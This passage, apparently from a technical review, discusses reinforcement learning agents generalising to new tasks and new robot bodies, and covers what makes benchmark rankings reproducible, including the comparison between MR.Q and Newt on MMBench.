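The ten held-out tasks in MMBench2 test a world model that predicts video. Five are MiniArcade games, two come from DMControl, two from OGBench, and one from ManiSkill3. Hansen and Wang had the model predict the results of possible actions over the next 32 steps, and a planner chose the most promising actions.

Without any data from the new tasks, the model scored 0.276, compared with 0.118 for random actions. It had some zero-shot competence even though it could not represent the new scenes accurately. When it compressed and rebuilt an image from an unseen task, the squared error was roughly 150 times as large as for a familiar task.

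Hansen and Wang then continued training the model on 50 episodes from each new task, along with episodes from ten familiar ones. They repeated this with data from different sources:

| Who or what chose the actions | Score on the new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the agent did nothing) | 0.163 |
| Random choice | 0.228 |
| A curiosity rule | 0.325 |
| A trained expert | 0.362 |
| A person at a keyboard | 0.362 |
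| All five sources combined | 0.390 |

The curiosity rule steered the agent toward situations that the model represented poorly. To find them, it turned the model's prediction into an image, compressed that image again and measured how much the result had changed. A large change suggested that the situation was unfamiliar to the model. This method achieved about 90% of the score from expert or human data, without needing either.

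The model scored lower after training on episodes in which the agent did nothing or acted at random. Hansen and Wang tested only three episodes per task, so chance may explain part of the drop. Still, "few-shot" results clearly depend on which examples the agent gets as well as how many, and a benchmark that fixes only the number does not control for the choice of examples.

### Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

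Hansen and colleagues trained a separate copy of Newt on each of 20 new tasks. They did not test whether each copy could still do the original 200 tasks, which matters to anyone who wants a single agent that keeps learning.

*Multitask Adaptation of World Model with Capabilities Retention* describes MACR, a method for adding ten tasks at once to a 70-task version of TD-MPC2. Five of the new tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite and five from Meta-World, the two sources of the original 70. The agent can no longer practise the old tasks, but it keeps some of its best recordings of them.

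MACR works in three stages:

1. The agent acts at random in each new task for a short time. It then finds the old task whose learned representation best predicts the movements it saw, and separately the one that best predicts the rewards. For "walker, run", it chose "walk backwards" for the movements and "run backwards" for the rewards.
2. It learns the ten tasks together, but can change its weights only in a restricted way. The method splits a table of weights W into three parts, W = UΣVᵀ, keeps U and V fixed and changes only the part in the middle. The network can recombine patterns it already has but can't add completely new ones.
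3. During this training, it also practises giving the same outputs as the old network on the stored recordings.

The agent trained for 100,000 steps on each new task. Afterwards, it kept 93.5% of its average score on the old tasks, compared with 34.6% with ordinary fine-tuning and 42% with the usual replay of old recordings. Discouraging changes to weights that mattered for old tasks preserved 86%, but the agent learned the new tasks less well.

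The practice in stage 3 was the most important protection. Without it, the score on the old tasks fell from 43 to 17 out of 100, while the score on the new tasks fell only from 73 to 69. Testing only the new tasks would have missed most of the damage. With the practice, the agent kept 93.5% of its earlier score on the old tasks, but 43 out of 100 is still modest.

Several of the new tasks closely resembled training tasks. The new tasks included "cheetah, run" and swinging a pendulum upright, while the 70 training tasks already included a version of "cheetah, run" and a task that required spinning a pendulum. The paper uses "zero-shot" for scores before any change to the weights, but by then the agent had already explored each new task and seen its rewards. This is a looser use of the term than in Hansen and colleagues' test.

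### The missing test: a whole new domain

None of these studies leaves a whole domain out of training. Newt and MR.Q trained on all ten domains of MMBench, and the held-out tasks for Vintix II, MMBench2 and MACR all come from domains in the training data. Polubarov and colleagues say that current models of their kind can't transfer to entirely unseen domains, because the network has separate layers for each group of tasks with the same inputs and outputs, and a new group would have none.

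Newt doesn't have this obstacle. Its padded inputs and written instructions would let it attempt a task from a domain it had never seen, so researchers could run the experiment with MMBench as it is. Box2D, with eight tasks, would be a good place to start. They could set four of these aside for testing and compare three agents:

| Agent | Training before the test |
|---|---|
| A | 192 tasks from the other nine domains |
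| B | 188 of those tasks, plus the other four from Box2D |
| C | None |

Comparing A with C would show how much training in other domains helps, and comparing B with A would show how much it helps to have seen the domain itself. A and B train on the same number of tasks, so the same budget would give them equal practice per task. Repeating the experiment for all ten domains, with several seeds, would take months on the hardware that Hansen and colleagues used.

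Some domains would need more care to leave out because they overlap with others. ManiSkill3 contains its own versions of tasks from MuJoCo and DMControl, so an agent trained without MuJoCo could still have trained on very similar bodies. DMControl and DMControl Extended would have to be left out together. Atari is more clearly separate, although MiniArcade includes a game in the style of Space Invaders. Leaving out Atari could show whether training on that game helps an agent play the real one, which it has to read from the console's memory.

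Researchers should report the scores before training and at several points afterwards. If A started no higher than C but reached the same score in half as many steps, training in other domains would have helped it learn faster without improving its initial performance.

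## Testing on bodies the agent has not seen

Newt's held-out tasks include both new goals and new bodies, so its average score can't show how much harder a new body is. A walker that can run and has to learn to flip has a new goal but the same body, so each action still drives the same joint and each observation still measures the same thing.

A new body can differ from those used in training in its joints, weight and sensors. The Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, has 12 joints and weighs 12.5 kilograms, while the Unitree H1, a humanoid, has 19 joints and weighs 51.4. Some robots can sense when a foot touches the ground, and others can't. Even if two robots have the same joints, the same command can have different effects. Turning a joint by 10 degrees moves the end of a 20-centimetre limb by about 3.5 centimetres and the end of a 40-centimetre limb by about 7, so a movement that keeps one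 robot balanced might tip another over.

Researchers have built networks that take a description of the body as input, because padding and separate layers give a network no information about what a new body's joints do.

### How a network can read a body

MetaMorph, which Agrim Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2022, was an early network that could control bodies with different numbers of parts. It is a Transformer, and it does this by treating each body part as a token and producing actions for each one. However, the robots in this line of work were flat or physically implausible.

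Bohlinger, Czechmanowski and colleagues (2024), in *One Policy to Run Them All*, applied the idea to models of real legged robots. Their network, URMA (Unified Robot Morphology Architecture), controls a robot that has to walk at a given speed in a given direction. It chooses actions in five steps:

1. For each joint, a small network takes in a fixed description, which includes the joint's position, axis, range and torque limit, as well as the robot's mass and size. It turns this into a list of weights that add up to 1.
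2. Another network takes in the joint's current angle and speed and its previous action, and turns them into a list of the same length. URMA multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
3. URMA adds up the results for all the joints. The total has the same length for a robot with 8 joints as for one with 24.
4. The core network combines this total with information about the feet and the whole robot, such as its tilt and the commanded speed, and produces another list of numbers.
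5. A decoder combines that list with each joint's description and current state to produce an action for the joint.

The first three steps correspond to this formula:

z = Σⱼ softmax(f(dⱼ)/τ) × g(oⱼ)

Here dⱼ is the description of joint j, oⱼ is its current state, and f and g are the two small networks. The softmax function produces the weights, and τ is a learned number that controls how evenly they are spread. A low τ puts nearly all the weight on one entry.

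This invented example uses lists of only three numbers:

| Joint | Weights from the description | Encoded current state | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 2, 1, 4 | 1.80, 0.05, 0.20 |
| Hip | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.10, 2.40, 0.20 |
| **Total** | | | **1.90, 2.45, 0.40** |

An ankle would add a row to the table, but the total would still contain three numbers.

Bohlinger and Peters (2025) simplified the last step in URMAv2, described in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*. The average action for a joint is now the dot product of the core network's output and the joint's weights. If the output were (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), the knee's action would be 0.445 and the hip's −0.10. A joint on a new robot gets similar weights to a familiar joint if their descriptions are similar, so the network can reuse what it has learned. If the new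 joint is unlike any in training, its weights may be poor.

### Four legs are easier than two

Bohlinger and colleagues trained URMA with PPO on 16 simulated robots, nine of them four-legged and most of the others humanoid, for 100 million steps per robot. They compared URMA with padding and with separate layers for each type of robot, a comparison the MMBench experiments did not include. URMA reached the highest average return, and padding did noticeably worse than the other two methods.

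They then left individual robots out of training. URMA controlled the A1 very well without training on it, but so did the network with separate layers for each type of robot, because the A1 closely resembles other four-legged robots in the training set. Success on the A1 is therefore little evidence that a network can use a description of a robot.

The Silver Badger is a better test because it has an extra joint in its spine and no foot sensors. URMA did better on it than the alternatives, and after another 20 million steps of training on this robot, only URMA had a good gait. However, URMA's zero-shot return on the H1 humanoid was 0.

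For URMAv2, Bohlinger and Peters increased the number of robots to 50 and varied their proportions, masses, joint axes and motors throughout training. One run could include up to 10 million variations, and the policy's description of the body changed with each. The researchers also made the network larger and raised the difficulty as the policy improved.

They again held out one robot at a time, with these results:

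| Held-out robot | Type | Result without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | Four legs | Walked very well on the real robot, even when pushed |
| Silver Badger | Four legs and a spine joint | Walked very well on the real robot, even when pushed |
| Booster T1 | Humanoid | The real robot walked forward and sideways, but often fell when turning or walking backward |
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid | Walked fairly well in simulation, with occasional falls |
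| Unitree H1 | Humanoid | Walked in simulation, but not stably enough to try on the real robot |

The real H1 walked well in every direction with a policy trained on all 50 robots, so the network could control it. The difficulty was controlling the H1 without having trained on it.

Results were weaker on held-out humanoids even though the collection contained 23 humanoids and only 15 four-legged robots, so a lack of similar training robots can't fully explain the difference. Humanoids are harder to balance, and a small error that a four-legged robot can tolerate may make a humanoid fall.

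### Robot arms

Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *AnyBody*, tested robot arms on two basic tasks, reaching a point and pushing a block. They used three kinds of new body: interpolation changes the dimensions of a familiar arm, composition combines familiar parts in a new way, and extrapolation introduces a different structure. To check that these differ in difficulty, they measured the similarity between vectors describing the test arm and the training arms, where a score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

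| Test | Training bodies | New body | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, simple | 10 versions of an arm with three main joints | Another version | 0.80 |
| Interpolation, complex | 10 rescaled Panda arms | The original Panda | 0.76 |
| Composition, parts | Simple robots and UR5 arms with various end pieces | A UR5 with a stick | 0.47 |
| Composition, skills | A simple robot that pushes with a plate, and a UR5 that reaches | A UR5 that must push with a plate | 0.49 |
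| Extrapolation, simple | Robots made of basic shapes | A chain-like robot | 0.45 |
| Extrapolation, complex | Nine arms, mostly real models | WidowX, another real arm | 0.42 |

One of the agents trained with PPO was based on MetaMorph's design. When reaching with a simple arm, it scored 64.2 with the familiar versions and 61.9 with a new version that differed only in its dimensions, on a scale where random actions score 0. The change in dimensions therefore lowered its score very little.

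This success depended on two other changes as well as the body description. Parakh and colleagues compressed the agent's return estimates with symlog and had it choose from a fixed set of joint movements. Before these changes, it scored only 12.3 on the new arm. With continuous actions, it tended to jitter and had trouble stopping at the target.

Zero-shot results were poor in most of the other tests. On the complex extrapolation test, agents essentially never pushed the block successfully. They also struggled with the Panda, although its similarity score is nearly as high as the simple arm's. So a rescaled arm can still be difficult if it has many joints to coordinate.

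Agents trained on several arms improved with some practice on the new arm, and they learned much faster than agents that started from scratch. But after 30,000 steps of practice at reaching with the more complex arms, they still performed much worse than agents fully trained on the test arm.

EmbodiBench covers many more arms. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMorpher*, generated 55 arms with different link lengths and joint arrangements and used 30 of them in each of ten tasks. The RoboMorpher method first learns to convert joint angles into a compact code and back, and to predict the position of each link. This training requires no demonstrations, because a program can calculate the positions from the arm's geometry.

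A policy using this code succeeded in 23.3% of 1,500 attempts, compared with 7.9% for one that predicted joint angles directly. Without the training on link positions, success fell to 5.3%, even though the network still received a description of the arm. The network apparently also has to learn how the joints determine the arm's position. None of RoboMorpher's attempts at stacking objects succeeded.

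EmbodiBench uses generated arms but doesn't yet test policies on new bodies. Lin and colleagues trained the code for joint angles without the test arms, but they trained the policy on 50 demonstrations for every combination of task and arm and tested it on those same arms. They could turn the benchmark into a zero-shot test by leaving some of the 55 arms out of policy training.

A policy that controlled the position of the hand instead of individual joints did better, at 32.0%. A command to move the hand 5 centimetres left means the same on every arm, and separate software for each robot works out the joint angles, which avoids part of the problem of new bodies. However, Parakh and colleagues point out that such commands ignore collisions between the rest of the arm and its surroundings, and that a robot can sometimes move an object with a part other than its hand.

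### What recordings can and can't show

Much of the interest in training across robot bodies comes from Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project that pooled demonstrations from many real robots. Other researchers used the collection to train general-purpose policies, including Octo. Their results showed that combining recordings from different robots can be useful, and that a policy can often adapt to a robot with a modest amount of extra data. But Parakh and colleagues note that the robots used for testing were usually also in the training data, so good results don't show that a policy can control a new body.

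Researchers also can't use demonstrations without rewards to answer most questions about online reinforcement learning. The demonstrations record what a skilled operator did, but not how much worse another action would have been. Without a simulator or robot, researchers can measure only how well an agent imitates the operator, not how many steps it needs to learn to control a new body or whether practice on other bodies helps it explore.

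Datasets with rewards can answer some of these questions. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, recorded a million steps from each of the 16 legged robots that Bohlinger and colleagues had used. One dataset contained only expert walking. In another, 70% of the steps came from early in training, when the robots walked badly. Abe, Osa and colleagues trained agents with implicit Q-learning, an offline method, on data from either one robot or all 16.

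| Robot | Expert data, alone | Expert data, pooled | 70% poor data, alone | 70% poor data, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Silver Badger (four legs) | 53.0 | 52.9 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| Unitree H1 (humanoid) | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| **Average of all 16** | **63.3** | **63.4** | **39.4** | **37.6** |

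Pooling expert data across robot bodies made almost no difference. Pooling mostly poor data greatly improved results for several four-legged robots and severely worsened them for two humanoids, while the average fell by less than 2 points. Tests that use only expert demonstrations could therefore miss a serious conflict between bodies. This matters for online learning because an agent's early experience consists mostly of poor attempts.

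Gradients conflicted more often when the datasets contained more poor data or more varied robots. Robots that benefited from pooling tended to have gradients that agreed more with those of the other robots. The correlation was 0.82, but only six robots were included, those whose scores changed by more than 10 points. Across all pairs of robots, those with more similar bodies tended to have more similar gradients, with a correlation of 0.63.

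Abe and colleagues used this pattern to reduce the conflicts. They represented each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, then grouped the robots by how similar their graphs were. The agent learned its value estimates from all the robots at once, but updated its policy with one group at a time. On the forward-walking dataset with 70% poor data, this raised the average return from 37.6 to 52.0. Grouping the robots at random raised it to 38.7, and grouping them by obvious types, such as four-legged and two-legged, reduced it to 34.5.

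Part of the improvement came from making more policy updates, since each group had its own updates. When Abe and colleagues gave the ordinary method the same number of updates and kept the total amount of data equal, it reached 44.2. Grouping similar bodies therefore accounted for about 8 points of the 14-point gain.

All of these results are for robots in the training data. When Abe and colleagues held out a robot, they tested the agent only after training it further on that robot's recordings, so their results are not evidence of zero-shot control. Pretraining on the other robots made the agent learn faster on all three held-out robots shown: a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a two-legged robot without a torso.

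### Predicting how a new body will move

Another approach is to use the body description in a world model. A slightly longer leg changes a robot's motion only slightly but may change its best gait abruptly. The physics of a new body could therefore be easier to predict than the right actions.

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) tests this argument with QWM, a version of Dreamer that also receives a description of the robot. QWM trained on seven four-legged robots and was tested on an eighth. The baselines were a PPO agent that received the same description but had no world model, and specialists trained on each test robot. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps and could end early if the robot fell.

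| New robot | PPO with the description | QWM | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | 530 steps | 949 steps | 981 steps |
| Unitree Go1 | 602 steps | 974 steps | 996 steps |
| Unitree B2 | 337 steps | 925 steps | 961 steps |

The PPO agent had matched QWM when both trained on all the robots, so its poor results here reflect trouble with new bodies rather than with walking in general. The B2 was the hardest test because it is larger, heavier and stronger than most of the training robots. QWM also controlled a real ANYmal-D and a real Go1, and neither fell in its ten one-minute trials.

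These results support using a world model, at least when there are few training bodies. They don't show that one is necessary, because URMAv2 also controlled new four-legged robots well without one, after training on many more bodies. QWM is also limited to robots with four legs and 12 joints, so it could not control the Silver Badger, which has a spine joint, or a humanoid.

World models that predict video also have to generate images of the new robot. In *XEWorld*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five two-armed robots. Each of the 25 tasks used the same starting object positions, lighting and camera for all five, so only the robot differed. They trained models on three robots and had them predict videos of the other two, Franka and Piper.

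All four models tested did worse on the new robots. For Franka, a standard measure of image error rose by 38% to 221%. The format of the actions also strongly affected the error. One model's error for Franka was 0.254 when it received joint angles as numbers, but 0.180 when it received a map of how each point on the robot would move across the image. Giving the model nine pictures of the new robot helped little, probably because it still couldn't predict how the robot would look in other poses.

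Franka and Piper differ from the training robots by similar amounts in where their arms can reach, but Franka looks less like the training robots than Piper does, and the models made larger errors on it. When Chen and colleagues held out each of the five robots in turn, prediction error correlated more strongly with difference in appearance (0.81) than with difference in reach (0.55). These correlations fit the comparison between Franka and Piper, but five robots are too few to be confident that appearance matters more.

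Training on 25 episodes with Franka reduced the error for that robot by 30%, but the error for the UR5, one of the original robots, rose by 69%. XEWorld measures only predictions, so it doesn't show how well an agent would control these robots. QWM avoids the problem of appearance by predicting quantities such as joint angles and speeds instead of images.

### More bodies or more kinds of body

In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) report the largest experiment on the number of training bodies. They generated 1,012 robots (348 humanoids, 332 four-legged and 332 six-legged) by varying the size of the limbs, the number of knees and the range of the joints. They kept about a fifth for testing and trained policies on increasing shares of the rest, from 5% to 100%.

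Training one policy on so many robots by reinforcement learning would have needed a lot of memory. Ai and colleagues instead trained a specialist for each robot with PPO, which took more than 2 trillion steps in total, and then trained a version of URMA to imitate the specialists. The results therefore show how well a shared policy can generalise from good examples, but not whether it could have learned the same behaviour by trial and error.

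Training on more bodies helped in every class, and using the full set instead of 5% of it could double the return on new robots. For four-legged and six-legged robots, most of the benefit came from the first 100 or so bodies. Results for humanoids kept improving up to the full set of about 280.

Each added robot also brought more data, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, Ai and colleagues kept the number of robots at 5% of the full set, or about 40, and increased the number of recordings for each. Four times as much data helped, but more than that made almost no difference, so the amount of data alone did not explain the benefit of adding new bodies.

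In the same experiment, training on a small, varied set of robots worked better than training on a much larger set of similar ones. On a test set with all three classes, a policy trained on about 40 robots of mixed types had a return of 18. Training on the full mixed set raised the return to nearly 30, two to five times that of policies trained on a single class. The single-class policies therefore scored no more than about 15, despite training on roughly 270 robots each.

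This comparison favours variety partly because the test set included all three classes. For new four-legged robots alone, training on 270 four-legged robots might work better than training on a mixture of 40 robots. The generated test robots also came from the same program as the training robots, so most of these tests are closer to interpolation than to extrapolation.

The full policy also controlled two real robots that were not in the training set. The Go2 walked well on grass and gravel, and could still walk when Ai and colleagues limited the movement of one knee. The H1 walked on a flat laboratory floor, though less reliably than the Go2. The full policy did better on the H1 than URMAv2 did without training on that robot, but the two policies learned in different ways, so the larger number of humanoid designs may not be the reason.

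Current methods can control new four-legged robots well when similar ones were in training, sometimes even when the new robot has an extra joint. They can control some new humanoids, but less reliably, and zero-shot control of unfamiliar robot arms is mostly poor. No result here shows an agent controlling a completely new type of body, such as a six-legged robot after training only on two-legged and four-legged ones.

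An agent's ability to control many kinds of new body depends more on the variety of its training bodies than on their number. But variety helps most when the training set includes enough similar robots of each type, and humanoids seem to need more than four-legged robots do. Adding a few very different robots to a large collection can make an agent worse at controlling those few, as happened with the H1 and G1 robots when Abe and colleagues pooled poor-quality data.

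## Checking that a ranking can be reproduced

Researchers compare two agents by their scores on familiar tasks, new tasks and new robot bodies. The comparison is of little use if another laboratory repeats it and ranks the agents in the opposite order. Repeating a training run with the same code and seed shows only that the original numbers are correct. To test whether the ranking holds, researchers also need to vary things that shouldn't affect it, such as the seed or the software library.

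### Seeds and code

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained the algorithm TRPO ten times on Gym's half-cheetah task, changing only the random seed between runs. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which would normally count as strong evidence of a real difference.

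Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a few splits are bound to produce an unusually large gap. Even so, a laboratory that did only five runs might have gotten either group. Large leads can also be due to chance. On a walking task, the algorithm ACKTR scored 44% higher than DDPG, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −81% to +112%.

Henderson and colleagues also used the same settings to run versions of the same algorithm written by different programmers. The table shows returns after two million steps, averaged over five runs.

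| Algorithm | Code | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO | rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| TRPO | OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| DDPG | OpenAI Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG | rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

On the half-cheetah task, the original TRPO code scored slightly higher than rllab's DDPG, though the difference was within the margin of error. With OpenAI's code for both algorithms, DDPG scored about 20 times as much as TRPO. The implementations differed in details that papers often leave out, such as the optimiser that fits the value estimates.

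Small choices within one version can matter just as much. PPO averaged 2,790 on Hopper when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. Both sizes were common in published work. The larger network might have done well with other settings, so a baseline's score means little unless someone has checked that the baseline works properly.

### Different tasks with the same name

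Two laboratories can use identical code for their agents and still train them on different problems. Meta-World's maintainers rewrote its reward functions after the first release, and Meta-World+ pointed out in 2025 that published comparisons had mixed results from the old and new versions. The problem is easy to miss because researchers report Meta-World results as success rates, which look comparable even when the agents learned from different rewards. An algorithm that is sensitive to the size of rewards could move up or down the ranking just because the reward functions changed.

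Version numbers help readers check that a ranking can be reproduced. Hansen and colleagues, for example, specify that MMBench uses version 4 of the MuJoCo tasks. But a version number doesn't help when two suites contain separately written tasks with the same name.

Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) studied this problem in *Can we hop in general?* using the Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward. Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite both include a Hopper simulated in MuJoCo. Gym's version has three joints and gets a reward bonus for staying upright, and the episode ends when it falls. The Control Suite's version has four joints and gets a reward between 0 and 1 per step, and the episode continues after a fall.

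The researchers ran each algorithm with 30 seeds, far more than usual. SAC is model-free, while ALM and MBPO learn a model of the environment. To see whether episodes ending early explained the difference, the researchers also tested a Gym version without early termination.

| Version of Hopper | SAC | ALM | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | Solves the task | As good as SAC or better | As good as SAC or better |
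| Gym, no early ending | About the same | About the same | Struggles |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Struggles | Earns no reward | Earns no reward |

The choice of suite changed both the scores and the ranking of the algorithms. A paper could have recommended learning a model if it used only Gym, or advised against it if it used only the Control Suite. Neither recommendation would be reliable, because TD-MPC2 also learns a model and does well on the Control Suite's Hopper.

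Early endings were not the main cause for SAC or ALM, but removing them hurt MBPO. MMBench removes them from all its MuJoCo and Box2D tasks, so an algorithm that does poorly there might still do well on the original versions.

A fourth algorithm, DIAYN, learns without rewards. It practises a set of behaviours and is trained to make each one easy for a second network to recognise. It learned to hop in various ways in its original tests on Gym's Hopper. When Voelcker and colleagues had it learn 20 behaviours on the Control Suite's version, it learned still poses, which are easy to tell apart, and the episode continues there even when the robot lies down. Gym's early endings had apparently helped produce the hopping that readers would have credited to the algorithm.

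Voelcker and colleagues accept that robots with different joints and rewards pose different tasks, but point out that few researchers care about the Hopper for its own sake. Researchers use it to represent a wider class of problems, and if an algorithm's success doesn't carry over to another one-legged robot that has to hop forward, it is hard to say what that class is.

### Settings, budgets and hardware

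The way researchers choose hyperparameters can favour one agent even if everything else is identical. Tuning separately for each problem can hide a weakness, as it did in experiments by Patterson and colleagues. Castro also describes a 2024 study, written with Obando-Ceron and others, in which the effect of hyperparameters on agents' scores and ranking varied widely between environments.

Unequal tuning can create a lead through luck alone. Suppose two agents are equally good, the choice of settings makes no difference, and random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 0.03. If a team tries 20 settings for its own agent and reports the best result, the expected gain from luck is about 0.056. If it tries only two for the competitor, the expected gain is about 0.017. The team's own agent therefore appears to lead by roughly 0.04. Rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds would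 remove this lead, but not one that came from finding better settings.

The length of training can also change how algorithms rank. Castro lists Atari experiments that range from 400,000 to 200 million frames, and notes that the ranking can be highly sensitive to this choice. In MMBench, Newt led the specialists early in training in some domains, but that lead had disappeared by 100 million steps. A researcher who stopped at 20 million steps could have concluded that joint training helps in DMControl.

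Researchers can give agents equal training time instead of equal steps. If a planning agent takes 100 steps per second and a simpler one takes 400, an hour of training gives them 360,000 and 1.44 million steps. Equal steps make more sense when experience is hard to collect, as it is on a real robot, and equal time when a fast simulator is available and computing is the main constraint. But training time also depends on the hardware. A second RTX 3090, for example, shortens Newt's training from 11.2 days to 7.3.

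Hardware can affect scores as well as speed. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a comparison of several implementations of IMPALA, an algorithm that gathers experience on many machines or processors at once. One implementation produced noticeably different learning curves on different hardware, even with identical hyperparameters. Another, designed to avoid this problem, produced consistent curves.

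Open RL Benchmark is a public collection of nearly 25,000 training runs, with more than eight years of combined running time. For each run, it stores the hyperparameters, all software versions and the exact command, including the seed. For runs from the CleanRL library, a tool can print the commands needed to install the same software and rerun the training.

The collection also reduces the number of runs needed to test a small change. Huang and colleagues changed how PPO calculates the targets for its value estimates, ran the modified version three times on each of 15 tasks, and compared the results with existing PPO runs. The change made PPO worse on Atari games and had little effect on the robot and Box2D tasks. They didn't have to run ordinary PPO again, and since they had its exact code, a different implementation couldn't have caused the drop. However, three runs per task are few, and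 recording a run perfectly doesn't reduce the effect of chance on its result.

### How MR.Q works

The comparison between MR.Q and Newt involves many of these problems. Hansen and colleagues compared Newt's results with and without its planner and concluded that planning "plays a key role in massively multitask online RL". Obando-Ceron and colleagues suspected that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict, whether or not the agent uses its predictions to plan. They tested this with MR.Q, an agent that had previously learned only one task at a time.

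MR.Q extends TD3, a model-free algorithm from 2018. It learns in four steps:

1. An encoder compresses the state and the instruction into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state.
2. From the latent state and an action, MR.Q predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the episode will end. Its errors are used to improve the encoder.
3. Two value networks estimate the return that will follow an action. To calculate a training target, TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates.
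4. The policy learns to choose actions with a high estimated value.

Once the policy has chosen an action, MR.Q carries it out without comparing alternatives. The full training loss is:

L = L_value + λ × L_prediction

Here λ controls how much the predictions matter. They affect behaviour only through the encoder, because the policy and value networks both use the latent state.

To limit overestimation, the agent computes its target from the lower of two value networks' estimates. Suppose the reward is 0.6, the discount factor is 0.99, and the networks value the next situation at 40 and 44. The target is 0.6 + 0.99 × 40 = 40.2. Using the higher estimate would give 44.2. If 44 was too high, the error would enter the new estimate and could spread to earlier situations, and the policy would learn to choose actions with overestimated values.

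Newt trains its encoder in a similar way but also uses its predictions to plan. Comparing the agents is therefore relevant to the question about planning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of planning because the agents differ in many other ways.

### What happened on MMBench

Obando-Ceron and colleagues used MMBench's tasks, instructions and scoring, and ran each agent with five seeds. They set the main training length at 10 million steps, a tenth of the original, to see which agent learned more from limited experience.

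| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Each of the ten domains, 10 million steps | MR.Q matched or beat Newt |
| All 200 tasks together, after 2 million steps | MR.Q scored 0.11 and Newt 0.08 |
| All 200 tasks together, rest of the run | MR.Q stayed 5–8% ahead, but the final scores were similar |
| Selected longer runs, up to 50 million steps | MR.Q matched or beat Newt |
| Images instead of states, five domains | MR.Q beat Newt |
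| TD3 without an encoder, four domains | TD3 matched or beat Newt |

They seem to have trained a separate agent on each domain for the results by domain, so most of the comparisons didn't require either agent to learn robot control and Atari games at the same time. Ten million steps would then be about 1.7 million per task in MuJoCo, which has six tasks, and 204,000 per task in Meta-World, which has 49. In the joint run, they are only 50,000 per task. MR.Q's lead in the joint run was small. For example, if Newt had scored 0.30 at some point, a 5% lead would have been only 0.015.

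The TD3 result is the most surprising, because this simpler agent neither plans nor learns to predict. In the original MMBench results, Newt had a higher overall score than FastTD3, a newer version of the same algorithm. Both results can be correct, because Hansen and colleagues used a different implementation with different settings and trained it for 100 million steps on all 200 tasks. TD3 may learn quickly at first or do well within a single domain, while Newt may benefit more from long training across many domains.

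Obando-Ceron and colleagues also measured training time in five domains. MR.Q reached high scores sooner than Newt, as expected, because Newt plans before each action. This difference in speed may be the paper's most useful result for someone with limited computing, since an agent that only matches Newt's score after a given number of steps is still preferable if it takes less time to run those steps.

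### Who tuned what

Each team knew one side of its comparison better than the other. Hansen and colleagues developed Newt, and Scott Fujimoto, one of the researchers who tested MR.Q against Newt, had helped develop both MR.Q and TD3. This is normal and doesn't mean either team was unfair, but people tend to get better results from systems they know well.

| | Newt against PPO and FastTD3 | MR.Q against Newt and TD3 |
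|---|---|---|
| Main budget | 100 million steps | 10 million steps |
| Tuning of the competitors | Several changes to PPO, which about doubled its score, and tests of one important FastTD3 setting | Not described |
| Newt's settings | Published in full | Not listed |
| Demonstrations | Newt used them | Not stated |

Hansen and colleagues describe in some detail how they tuned PPO and FastTD3. For PPO, they enlarged the network, collected longer stretches of experience before each update and divided rewards by ten. For FastTD3, they found it critical to add up eight real rewards before relying on a value estimate. They don't report how much effort they put into tuning Newt, so readers can't tell whether all three agents were tuned equally thoroughly.

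Obando-Ceron and colleagues call their TD3 baseline "well-tuned" but don't explain how they tuned it. Their code is public, so other researchers can examine the settings. They report following Newt's training protocol, which could include the demonstrations, but don't say which agents used them. MR.Q's lead would be more impressive if only Newt used demonstrations. If both agents used them, the comparison would be fairer but would no longer measure learning from scratch.

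One of Newt's settings could have put it at a disadvantage in the shorter runs. The restriction that keeps its planner close to the copied policy disappears only after 12 million steps. In a run of 10 million steps, the restriction's average strength would be 68% and a fifth of it would remain at the end, so Newt would never have planned freely. Hansen and colleagues also describe the restriction as lasting for the first 12% of training, which would be only 1.2 million steps in the shorter run. It isn't clear which schedule the later experiments used.

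Newt's low update rate is a less likely explanation. Obando-Ceron and colleagues increased the number of updates per environment step for both MR.Q and Newt in five groups of tasks. MR.Q improved consistently, while Newt improved less.

### What the shared testbed settled

Both teams used the same task versions, interface and scoring, so they avoided the kind of confusion that arose over the two Hoppers. The later results show that an agent that doesn't plan can do at least as well as Newt on MMBench's domains with a budget of 10 million steps.

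They don't show that planning is useless to Newt. Removing a part from a system tests whether that system relies on it, and a different system may manage without it. Newt's policy may be weak because the planner normally does much of the work. A full test would combine both learning methods with both ways of acting:

| | Acts directly on its policy | Plans before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Newt's learning method | Tested by Hansen and colleagues | Tested by both teams |
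| MR.Q's learning method | Tested by Obando-Ceron and colleagues | Missing |

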